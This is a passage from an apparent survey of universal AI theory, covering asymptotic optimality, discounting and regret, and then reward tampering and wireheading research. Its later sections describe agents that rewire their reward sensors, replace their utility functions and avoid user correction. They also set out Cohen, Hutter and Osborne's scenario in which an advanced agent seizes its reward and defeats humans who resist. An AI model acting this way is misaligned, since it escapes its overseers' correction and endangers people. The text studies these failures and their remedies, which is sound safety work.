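- weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average gap over the first n steps goes to 0 as n grows.

A weakly optimal agent may keep making bad mistakes forever, provided that the fraction of time it spends on them tends to zero. Under both definitions, an agent that walks into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because no other policy could do better from there.

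Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter then asked what any policy could achieve in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They found that:

- For computable discount weights, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal.
- No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, whatever the discount.
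- With quadratic weights, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not.
- With geometric weights, a weakly optimal policy exists, but it is uncomputable.

The second result has a short proof. If a program can compute the agent's next action, an environment can run the same program and give a reward of 1 for any other action. The agent then gets 0 at every step, while the best policy gets 1.

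The third result is more surprising, since Hutter had recommended quadratic weights in 2006. Its proof constructs two environments that the agent can't tell apart:

1. In the first environment, the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 1/4. A weakly optimal agent has to choose up nearly all the time.
2. Suppose the agent nevertheless played down throughout the stretch from step n to step 2n, for infinitely many n. Each such stretch contains about half of the weight that remains at its start. Until step 1.5n, the agent's value is at least 1/16 below the optimum, and these steps are a quarter of the first 2n. The average gap would keep returning to at least 1/64, so the agent wouldn't be weakly optimal.
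3. After some step T, the agent therefore never again plays down throughout such a stretch.
4. The second environment is the same, except that playing down from step n to step 2n, for any n after T, makes down pay 1 from then on. The agent never does this, so it sees the same rewards as before and has a value of at most 1/2. Always playing down would have a value close to 5/8, because about half of the weight would go to rewards of 1/4 and half to rewards of 1. The gap stays at about 1/8 or more forever.

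This construction doesn't work for geometric weights. With γ = 0.95, a reward that takes a thousand steps to unlock is worth practically nothing, so an agent loses little by never finding it. The agent only has to discover improvements within a constant horizon, and it can test for them less and less often.

Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent uses a list of all deterministic computable environments. It usually follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits its history. At step n, it starts exploring with probability 1/n, choosing actions by coin flips for about log n steps. On average, it explores for fewer than 200 of the first million steps.

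Suppose the agent's current model leads it to overlook a better policy, and that following the better policy for h steps would expose the error. If the agent has two actions, each long enough burst follows that policy with a probability of about 2^(−h). Because h is fixed, this probability stays the same, so over infinitely many bursts the agent is certain to expose the error. If the horizon grew with age, the probability would shrink and the argument would fail as stated, although Lattimore and Hutter expect it to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of t.

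The guarantee doesn't include a bound on speed. With γ = 0.95, 1% of the weight lies more than 90 steps ahead, and the bursts take more than 10^27 steps to reach a length of 90.

### Inq

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that strong optimality is impossible relies on the agent being deterministic. An agent that randomises can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring goes to 0, for instance by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. Cohen, Catt and Hutter used this to construct Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019).

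Most of the time, Inq takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs, as AIXI does. Otherwise it explores by following an "expedition", a plan for the next m steps that maximises the expected information gain. The Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent pursues the same quantity. The probability of taking the next action of a given m-step expedition is the smaller of

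1/(m²(m+1)) and η · (expected information gain),

where η is a constant. The more Inq expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore.

An m-step expedition in progress may have begun at any of the last m steps, including the present one. The m-step expeditions together therefore have a probability of at most 1/(m(m+1)), which is 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two and 1/12 for three. Over all m, these limits add up to 1, as the quadratic discount weights do.

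Inq never commits itself to finishing an expedition, because if it had to finish every one, the value of its policy would drop sharply whenever it began a long one. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition at random three times in a row, which has a probability of at most 1 in 46,656.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in all computable environments, including random ones. Their prior makes the total information that Inq can expect to gain finite, so the expected gain from each expedition goes to 0, as does the probability of exploring. Since the agent gains nothing in the limit from even the most informative expeditions, it must have learned to predict the results of every m-step course of action, for any fixed m.

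The proof now needs a condition on the discount. For every ε there must be a single number m such that, at every age, the rewards more than m steps ahead carry at most a share ε of the remaining weight. Predictions that are accurate for m steps are then enough. Geometric weights meet this condition, but quadratic weights don't, because at age t the share beyond m steps is t/(t+m), which approaches 1 as t grows.

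An agent with a growing horizon must predict accurately further and further ahead, and it may never learn fast enough to do so. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they leave the question open. They also note that no computable policy, even one that randomises, can be strongly optimal in this class.

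They ran experiments comparing an approximation of Inq with two other agents. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. BayesExp has exploration phases in which it maximises information gain. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) calls Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp the most interesting of the agents known to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

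Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling had to find a reward dispenser in a gridworld, with the same discount and planning settings that Aslanides and colleagues had used. On a 10 by 10 grid, all three did about equally well. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling often picked an environment whose dispenser was too far away for its six-step planner, and then acted at random. But exploring a gridworld well mostly means visiting new tiles, so this is an easy test for agents that seek information.

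### The cost of learning

Asymptotic optimality does not account for how much reward an agent loses while it learns. Regret measures this loss as the expected total reward, without discounting, that the best informed policy would have collected by step m, minus what the agent collects. The average loss per step stays constant if regret grows in proportion to m, and goes to 0 if regret grows more slowly.

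A Bayesian agent with geometric discounting can have linear regret even in a bandit problem, where it only has to choose repeatedly among levers with unknown rewards. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.96, one of the others always gives 1, and the remaining 99 always give 0. The agent knows this but doesn't know which lever gives 1.

With γ = 0.95, trying the unknown levers until one gives a reward has a value of about 0.20, compared with 0.96 for the first lever. The agent therefore always pulls the first lever, losing 0.04 per step. After a million steps it has lost 40,000, whereas a complete search would have lost less than 100. The gain from finding the best lever lasts forever, but geometric discounting makes it worth only as much as a single reward of 0.04/(1−γ) = 0.8. The agent would search only if γ were above about 0.9992.

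If the payouts are random, the agent may explore at first, but an unlucky start can convince it that the better lever isn't worth another try. It then stops pulling that lever and never corrects its mistake. Lattimore and Hutter explain in their 2013 paper that such an agent has no incentive to explore beyond a certain amount, because the reward from extra knowledge comes too late. By contrast, some bandit algorithms have regret that grows only logarithmically.

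*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a version of the lever example to show that searching can lose more reward than not searching. Over the first 100 steps, the Bayesian agent loses only 4 units of reward, while an agent that searches loses about 50. Thompson sampling searches because the best lever is an unknown one in every environment it might pick.

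Their version of Thompson sampling picks an environment, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and then picks again. For any weights with a finite sum, the expected gap between its value and the optimal value goes to 0, which they call optimality in mean.

However, the agent is not strongly optimal. In the counterexample, it repeatedly picks an environment in which a better reward lies two steps away. After the first step, turning back would be best, but the agent is committed to taking the second. With geometric weights, its value therefore falls at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the optimum infinitely often.

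Leike and colleagues also prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than m. The proof adapts Hutter's 2006 comparison between discounted value and average reward, and it needs three conditions on the discount:

- Every weight is positive. Otherwise, the agent might do something costly at a step with no weight.
- The weights never increase. If they went up and down, the agent could take its losses at the steps with little weight.
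- The effective horizon grows more slowly than t. If it grew in proportion to t, the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its whole life on exploration.

Geometric weights meet all three conditions. But the environment must also be recoverable, meaning that an agent that acts badly up to step t and then switches to the best policy loses an amount of value that goes to 0 as t grows. Geometric weights make this very hard to meet, because recovery would have to become faster over time. Suppose a wrong turn always takes ten steps to undo. With γ = 0.95, those ten steps carry 40% of the remaining weight no matter how large t is, so the loss doesn't shrink.

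Leike and colleagues therefore suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows like the square root of t. The results so far compare as follows:

| | Geometric (γ = 0.95) | e^(−√t)/√t | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weight in the next 10 steps, at step 100 | 40% | 39% | 9% |
| The same at step 10,000 | 40% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Is Thompson sampling optimal in mean? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is there a weakly optimal agent? | yes | yes (BayesExp) | no deterministic one |
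| Is Inq strongly optimal? | yes | open | open |
| Do the weights meet the regret conditions? | yes | yes | no |

The weights in the middle column seem a good compromise for an agent in a world where mistakes take time to undo. Even so, none of these guarantees protects an agent from traps. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because it might contain a large reward.

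### How nearly a computer can approximate AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable, but some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. A number is limit computable if a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to it, even if nobody can tell how close any given estimate is. Kolmogorov complexity is an example, since a program can keep track of the shortest description it has found so far. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that a model of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be of any use in guiding practical research.

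They prove that AIXI isn't limit computable, but that an ε-optimal version is. This version can choose any action whose value is within a small ε of the best. One obstacle to computing AIXI is ties. If the estimated values of two actions get closer and closer, no finite calculation can show whether the true values are equal or differ by a tiny amount. The ε-optimal version avoids this problem because either action is good enough.

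The other obstacle is the infinite future, because a computer can only add up rewards to some step m. Later rewards contribute at most Γ_(m+1)/Γ_t to the value at step t, which goes to 0 as m grows because the discount weights have a finite sum. If the agent knows its environment and the environment is computable, a program can therefore calculate the value to any desired accuracy in finite time.

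AIXI's universal mixture complicates this, because a program can only approximate its probabilities from below, and under some hypotheses the percepts may stop. AIXI's formula counts only imagined runs that last until step m, and lets m grow without limit. A longer look-ahead adds rewards but also removes the runs that have ended, along with the rewards they had already brought, so the result can go down as well as up. Leike and Hutter show that, under this definition, even the ε-optimal version isn't limit computable.

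They solve the problem by defining value recursively, as the reward at the next step plus the value of what follows, so an early reward counts even if the percepts stop later. Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total. The finite sum of the weights keeps the total bounded, so it converges. With a fixed lifetime, m doesn't have to grow without limit, so the ε-optimal version is limit computable under either definition.

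### An experiment with three discounts

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested different discounts in AIXIjs. To isolate the discounts' effect, they used an agent that already knows its environment.

At each step, the agent can either take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move one place along a chain for no reward. Moving along six times in a row earns 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, while always moving along earned 33,000.

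The agent planned by sampling possible futures. For geometric and hyperbolic discounting, it looked 10 steps ahead and used 10,000 samples per decision. For power discounting, with weights t^(−β), it looked 7 steps ahead and used 100,000 samples, because the weights soon became so small that the planner's exploration term would otherwise have outweighed the differences between actions.

With geometric discounting, Lamont and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 1 in increments of 0.1. The agent always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less, and always went for the large one when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, which they attributed to sampling error when the values are close. An exact calculation puts the switch at a γ of about 0.36 or 0.44, depending on whether the large reward counts as five or six steps away. The agent never departed from the plan it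 had made one step earlier.

With hyperbolic discounting, Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward now and start along the chain at the next step. It never started, and all 200 of its actions contradicted its previous plan. This illustrates time inconsistency well, but the effect of κ is puzzling. The agent was short-sighted for smaller κ and far-sighted for larger κ, although a larger κ should make it more short-sighted. By their formula, an agent that planned exactly would go for the large reward at every κ they tested, and would put it off forever at about κ = 10.

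Power discounting should make the agent more far-sighted with age. With weights of t^(−5), for example, an agent that planned exactly would take the small reward three times and then start along the chain at step 4. Lamont and colleagues conclude that their agents' behaviour matched theory as long as the planner's settings were suitable. For hyperbolic discounting, the kind of behaviour they saw matches theory, but the values of κ at which they saw it do not.

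### Learning returns without a model

AIXI, Inq and Thompson sampling all use explicit models of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning it learns directly from experience which actions lead to high rewards. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) as the first model-free agent proven near-optimal in general environments.

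AIQI predicts its own return, which is the discounted sum of its future rewards multiplied by 1−γ. The return is an infinite sum, so AIQI cuts it off after H steps:

R_(t,H) = (1−γ)·(r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(t+H−1)).

It then rounds the result down to a multiple of 1/M, which leaves M possible values to predict. The cut-off changes the return by at most γ^H and the rounding by less than 1/M. With γ = 0.95, H = 90 and M = 100, the total error is below 0.02.

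AIQI combines many return predictors in a Bayesian mixture, as AIXI does with environments. It picks a random action with small probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

If H is 90, the agent doesn't know the return from step t until it receives the reward at step t + 89, so it can't include the latest returns in the history from which it predicts the next one. AIQI therefore records the return only at every N-th step, where N is at least H, so that each recorded return is complete before the next prediction. It uses N predictors in rotation, so one of them is ready at every step.

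Kim and Lee prove that for any ε greater than 0, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that the gap between its value and the optimal value eventually stays within ε. The theorem requires τ to be at most ε(1−γ)/10, M to be at least 10/(ε(1−γ)), and H to be long enough that γ^H is at most ε(1−γ)/10. N must exceed H by at least log(ε/5)/log γ, because the proof also needs accurate predictions along imagined futures of that length. For ε = 0.1, this gives:

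| γ | Largest τ | Smallest M | H | Smallest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 149 | 226 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 917 | 1,307 |

A more patient agent needs finer rounding and longer returns, and may explore less often. Inq's probability of exploring goes to 0, but AIQI always explores with a constant probability τ, so its gap need not shrink to 0. The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes.

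Its main assumption is that the mixture contains the true probabilities of the agent's returns. This is harder to satisfy than AIXI's assumption about environments, because the returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixture itself. Kim and Lee satisfy it using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that call the same oracle.

They also prove that AIQI eventually comes within ε of the highest value under a Bayesian mixture of environments, which is what AIXI maximises. But AIQI is worse at learning from another agent's history. If the other agent always made a mistake after taking the better path, AIQI learns that this path leads to low returns and avoids it. AIXI can work out from the same history what a more skilful agent would achieve on that path, provided the history contains enough information.

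The main proofs assume geometric discounting. Kim and Lee extend them to weights that fall faster than a geometric sequence, but not to the quadratic weights or the e^(−√t)/√t weights that Leike and colleagues suggested.

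## Agents that can interfere with their reward, 2016 to 2022

The guarantees for Inq, Thompson sampling and AIQI concern how much reward an agent collects, and an agent with a delusion box collects the maximum while doing nothing useful. From 2016, several researchers treated reward as an event in the world that an agent can cause like any other. They used the term "wireheading" for an agent taking control of its reward signal or sensors. They looked for designs that give an agent no reason to wirehead, and asked what would happen without such designs.

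### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward signal because people find it easier to reward good results than to write down a utility function. In value reinforcement learning, the agent assumes that there is a true utility function on states and treats reward as evidence about that function.

The model covers a single action and a single reward. The agent takes an action a, leading to a state s. A judge sees s and issues a reward equal to the true utility of s. The agent's sensors, which are part of s, may pass this reward on unchanged or alter it, and the agent sees only the result, r. If the agent has rewired its sensors to read 1, it sees r = 1 whatever reward the judge issues.

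The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(s | a) and B(r | s) are its predictions of the next state and of the reward it will see there. C(u) is its prior probability that u is the true utility function, and C(u | s, r) is the updated probability after it has seen r in s. Since each u predicts exactly one reward for each state, the update rules out every u with u(s) ≠ r. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s).

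The agent imagines a state and a reward, works out what it would then believe about the utility function, and rates the state accordingly.

With this formula alone, V(a) is still the expected reward, because every function left after the update has u(s) = r, so the average of u(s) over them is r. The agent therefore treats a forged reward as proof that the state is good.

Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's choice of actions. It may take an action only if, in every state s that might result,

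B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r,

where C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the functions that give s the utility r. In other words, the rewards the agent expects to see must be as likely as its beliefs about the true utility function imply.

This condition removes the observed reward from the value. By Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) is C(u)/C(r | s) if u(s) = r and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by B(r | s) and summing over r cancels the denominator and leaves C(u), so

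V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

The agent can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can no longer gain by choosing what the reward will tell it.

Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that must learn what counts as winning at chess. The agent can either keep the game level or lose it, and the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. A level game has a utility of 0. A loss has a utility of −1 under the true utility function, u_1, and 1 under an alternative, u_2. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to u_1 and 1/3 to u_2.

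| Plan | Reward the agent expects to see | Value without the condition | Does the condition allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Lose and leave the sensor alone | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (probability 1/3) | −1/3 | yes |
| Lose and fix the sensor at 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Without the condition, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor, because a reward of 1 after a loss would prove that u_2 is right. The condition forbids this, since the agent would be certain to see a reward that its own beliefs make only 1/3 likely. It keeps the game level instead. (Everitt and Hutter add that the agent may also swap the rewards 1 and −1. After a loss, though, a swap would raise the probability of seeing a 1 from 1/3 to 2/3, which violates their condition.)

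The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, because they can check the condition by querying the agent's beliefs. However, B and C must agree whenever the sensors are intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states where the sensors are certainly intact and solving for the C(u) that fits B there. In a toy experiment with 20 states, seven possible rewards and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always went to a state that fixed its reward at the maximum. Under most settings, the condition restricted the other agent to states with intact sensors.

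One of the candidate functions might assign each state the reward the agent observes in it. This function fits every observation, tampered or not, and an agent maximizing it would have an incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior probability may be too small to matter.

They also leave open how to extend this to many steps. A simple approach would be to update C after each reward and maximise expected utility under the latest version, which would give the agent a slightly different goal at each step. The agent could then serve its present goal better by preventing itself from learning.

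### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Whether an agent would interfere with its own goal in this way depends on how it evaluates its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give each action two parts: an ordinary action, and a choice of the utility function the agent will have at the next step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agents use geometric discounting. They compare three agents:

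- The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- The ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function. It predicts its own actions as if its present policy would choose all of them, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- The realistic agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but it predicts the actions that its changed self would choose.

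Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Say that it averages a utility of 0.6 per step by playing properly. Its changed self would be content with any result and play at random, averaging 0.1 by the original function. (The figures are invented.) With γ = 0.9, the agents value the two options as follows:

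| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. Doing so has a value of 10, which is 1/(1−γ), the highest possible, so no way of playing chess can have a higher value. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent would afterwards pursue only its own survival, in order to keep receiving utility, and could be hard to stop.

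The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may choose either option. It risks damaging itself by accident, because it doesn't take into account that a damaged agent acts differently.

The realistic agent keeps its utility function because, if it made the change, it would expect 0.6 from the present step and only 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 from all later steps. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, in the situations that actually arise. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so a policy that acted worse after any possible percept would have a strictly lower value than its present one, and an optimal agent wouldn't choose it.

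Hibbard had proved a similar result for an agent that changes itself only if it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that the realistic agent is safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard's result also shows that his agent has no reason to change its discount. An agent with hyperbolic discounting would have one, since it can foresee that it will later abandon its present plans.

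Keeping the original utility function helps only if that function is good. A realistic agent whose utility function returns the reward will preserve the function and tamper with the program that sends the reward. It will also resist designers who want to correct its function, and it may switch off its own exploration because exploring reduces utility.

### Altering the reward function or its inputs

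Designers therefore need an agent that does not interfere with its goal system but lets people correct it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the goal system is a program on a computer the agent can reach. The paper calls this program the implemented reward function and distinguishes it from the intended reward function, which rewards what people actually want. An agent can get unintended reward by altering the program or by feeding it false information.

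Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area).

The intended values are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but someone has set them the wrong way round. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the values. Each of two tiles flips the sign of one value when the agent stands on it. The agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. An ordinary reward-maximising agent uses the tiles to set both values to 1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

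The first remedy comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. Here S_t is the state at step t, θ_t is the values in force at step t, and R(S_t; θ) is the reward for that state under values θ. At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the expected sum of R(S_t; θ_t) over future steps, while Schmidhuber's agent maximises that of R(S_t; θ_k), so it judges all future states by its current reward function. Changing the function later doesn't directly raise this sum.

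However, if the function changes anyway, the agent's plans change with it, much as they do under hyperbolic discounting. An agent that foresees this, such as the realistic agent, has an incentive to protect its function. In the grid, the realistic agent avoids the user and collects rocks.

The alternative agent plans as if it will always keep its current reward function. It has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. It heads for the rocks, passes the user on the way, and collects diamonds once the user has corrected the values. Everitt and colleagues had treated the ignorant agent's indifference as a hazard in 2016. Here the same indifference lets people correct the agent, although the agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

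These conclusions rest on assumptions about the reward function:

- It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It rates states of the world and ignores which reward function is in force.
- It reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change it to learn from the user's reaction.

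The agent that foresees changes needs all three assumptions. The agent that ignores them doesn't need the last one.

A second remedy resembles value reinforcement learning. The agent treats the intended function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the grid, it goes to the user immediately and then collects diamonds. But the designers must specify how likely each correction is under each intended function, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this from experience. The agent might also extract evidence by unwelcome means, such as forceful interrogation.

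A variant avoids specifying these probabilities. The agent maximises the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, this is the function that rewards diamonds. Tampering can't alter what would have happened under a different policy. But for the same reason, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

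None of this stops an agent from falsifying the inputs to its reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in this view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Judging the future by the current reward function doesn't help, because the function stays the same and only its inputs are false.

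In principle, a reward function that reads the whole history can solve this problem. If some deterministic policy does the task reliably, the function can give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. But a designer who knows such a policy could install it directly.

Everitt and colleagues find it more practical for the reward function to take the agent's beliefs about the state as input, as Hibbard proposed. But an update to the agent's predictive model can then reverse how the reward function ranks plans, because one model may record 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor may record it as (0.1, 0.9). An agent that foresees this may resist improvements to its model, while one that plans as if its model will stay the same does not.

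Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering if it ignores future changes and has a belief-based reward function. They assume that the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and that the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. They analyze incentives in a causal model and leave experimental tests to later work.

### Two explanations of the same reward

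AIXI has only the rewards it has received so far, with no reward function to apply to imagined futures. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), Michael Cohen, one of Inq's designers, and his co-authors argue that an advanced agent in this position will eventually try to control its reward. They suppose that the agent's designers have an ideal measure of success, a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the number in the image and sends it to the agent as its reward.

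The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which it is the number in the camera's image. Both models fit the data equally well as long as nothing comes between the camera and the box. They lead to different behaviour, however, because holding a sheet of paper with a "1" on it in front of the lens gives maximal reward only in the proximal model.

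The argument needs six assumptions, paraphrased here:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does. Both models therefore occur to it.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on them.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. An experiment to tell the models apart is cheap according to both.
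5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in a game if winning is possible.

If assumptions 1 to 4 hold, the agent tests the two models, for instance by briefly covering the lens with a piece of paper that has a number on it. Suppose the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 1, and the reward is 1. This refutes the distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box. No experiment of this kind can refute the proximal model, in which the reward depends on the camera's image, because that is how the reward is produced. The agent then has a reason to control the image the camera records.

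A calculation shows how the discount affects the decision to test. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of p. Covering the lens costs one step of work. If the proximal model is right, it brings a reward of 1 at that step and every later one, and if the distal model is right, the agent gets nothing for that step and goes back to work. The test is worthwhile once

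p/(1−p) > 1 − γ.

The probability p must exceed 1/3 when γ = 0.5, but only about 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Under the universal mixture, an agent with γ = 0.99 would skip the test if the proximal model needed at least 7 bits more than the distal one. With γ = 0.999999, this would take 20 bits. The more patient the agent is, therefore, the stronger the bias must be for assumption 3 to fail. An accident that briefly covers the lens could give the agent the same evidence without the test.

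Assumption 5 implies that there is probably some way for the agent to secure its reward permanently. People would try to prevent this, so the agent would have to stop them, and by assumption 6 it would probably succeed. It could always make its reward slightly safer by using more resources to protect it, including resources that people need to live. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would likely not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

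### Which assumptions might fail

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the premise that an agent trained with reward will want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he describes reward as a signal the learning algorithm uses to change the agent, making the kinds of computation that led to the reward more likely in similar situations.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is attending to trash and bins when it is rewarded, so the training strengthens its habits of recognising trash and putting it away. Later, the robot may learn that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it should, because its training has made it pursue putting trash away, and pressing the button would train it to press the button more and put away less trash.

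Turner expects an agent's interest in reward to be secondary, as it is in most people. Certain learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the most reward, but he argues that the conditions for those proofs don't hold in the real world, since an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Selecting agents for high reward also doesn't guarantee that they pursue it. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproductive success, but they mostly pursue other things.

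This objection denies assumption 1 if that assumption means the agent forms hypotheses about reward to find out what its goal is. An agent could understand exactly where its rewards come from and still have no interest in getting them.

One reply to Turner's objection is that a trained agent's deeper motives don't matter, because if training includes opportunities to tamper with the reward, the policy with the highest reward takes them. But this assumes that training finds that policy, which is the point in dispute. Turner accepts that AIXI explicitly maximises reward, and says that it would take control of its reward and kill people. He doubts that AIXI is the limit of any real trained system. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning in a model of the environment. His objection therefore doesn't affect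 the argument about AIXI, and how strongly it applies to other systems depends on how their designers train them.

Other responses reject different assumptions. Under Everitt and Hutter's restriction on actions, assumption 3 fails if every candidate utility function assigns value to states of the world rather than to the observed reward, because the proximal goal then has no prior weight. Such a prior is difficult to build. Cohen and colleagues also discuss inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers people's goals from their behaviour. However, Everitt and Hutter point out that this agent may also manipulate its evidence so that it infers an easier goal.

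Imitators and quantilizers do not satisfy assumption 2, because neither picks the action with the highest expected reward. An imitator does what a person would do, and a quantilizer picks at random from the better actions a person might take. Both designs limit how far the agent can surpass people.

Assumption 5 fails for an agent with few possible actions, such as a chess program. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) had already warned that an agent able to neutralise all threats could then give itself maximal reward. It proposed sealing the agent and its operator in a room and having the agent maximise only the rewards it receives before the door opens. This is a form of myopia, another approach on Cohen and colleagues' list. A short horizon discourages long schemes, but also makes the agent worse at long projects that people want.

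### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) considers an agent that never perceives its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may be costly. By contrast, Turner's agents receive rewards during training, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent receives one at every step.

The lamp in the locked room illustrates this, if the agent can now press the button and also unlock the door to look. A lit lamp is just as valuable when the agent isn't looking, so the reward isn't a function of what it has observed so far. Kosoy replaces that function with what she calls an instrumental reward function, which can depend on how the world would respond to various experiments, whether or not the agent ever runs them.

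This approach lets the designer specify a goal beyond the agent's present observations without having to find a lamp inside each program. A picture of a lit lamp needn't count as a lit lamp if another experiment, such as touching it, would tell them apart. The designer can't use this approach to express a preference between worlds that no experiment can distinguish, so it doesn't help with a lamp that the agent can never see. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, also drop the assumption that rewards are always observable, in a setting closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

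Because experiments cost reward, the discount determines whether they are worth running. Say that the lamp starts on or off with equal odds, and that checking it takes ten steps, during which it has no power. The agent then presses the button if necessary, and the lamp stays on for good. If the agent never checks, it expects 1/2 at every step. With values multiplied by 1−γ, so that the maximum is 1, the two plans compare as follows:

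| γ | Never check | Check first | Shortfall of the better plan from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 does best by not learning the lamp's state. As γ approaches 1, the ten steps, like any fixed number of steps spent on experiments, carry a share of the weight that shrinks to 0. The agent's discounted regret, meaning its shortfall from an agent that knew the lamp's state from the start, therefore also goes to 0.

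Kosoy derives a regret bound for agents with imperceptible rewards in the limit where γ approaches 1. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret counts every loss from the first step on, and early losses matter less only because the agent becomes more patient as γ rises. Each agent still has a γ below 1, so its total reward is finite and the problem of Hutter's endless worker doesn't arise.

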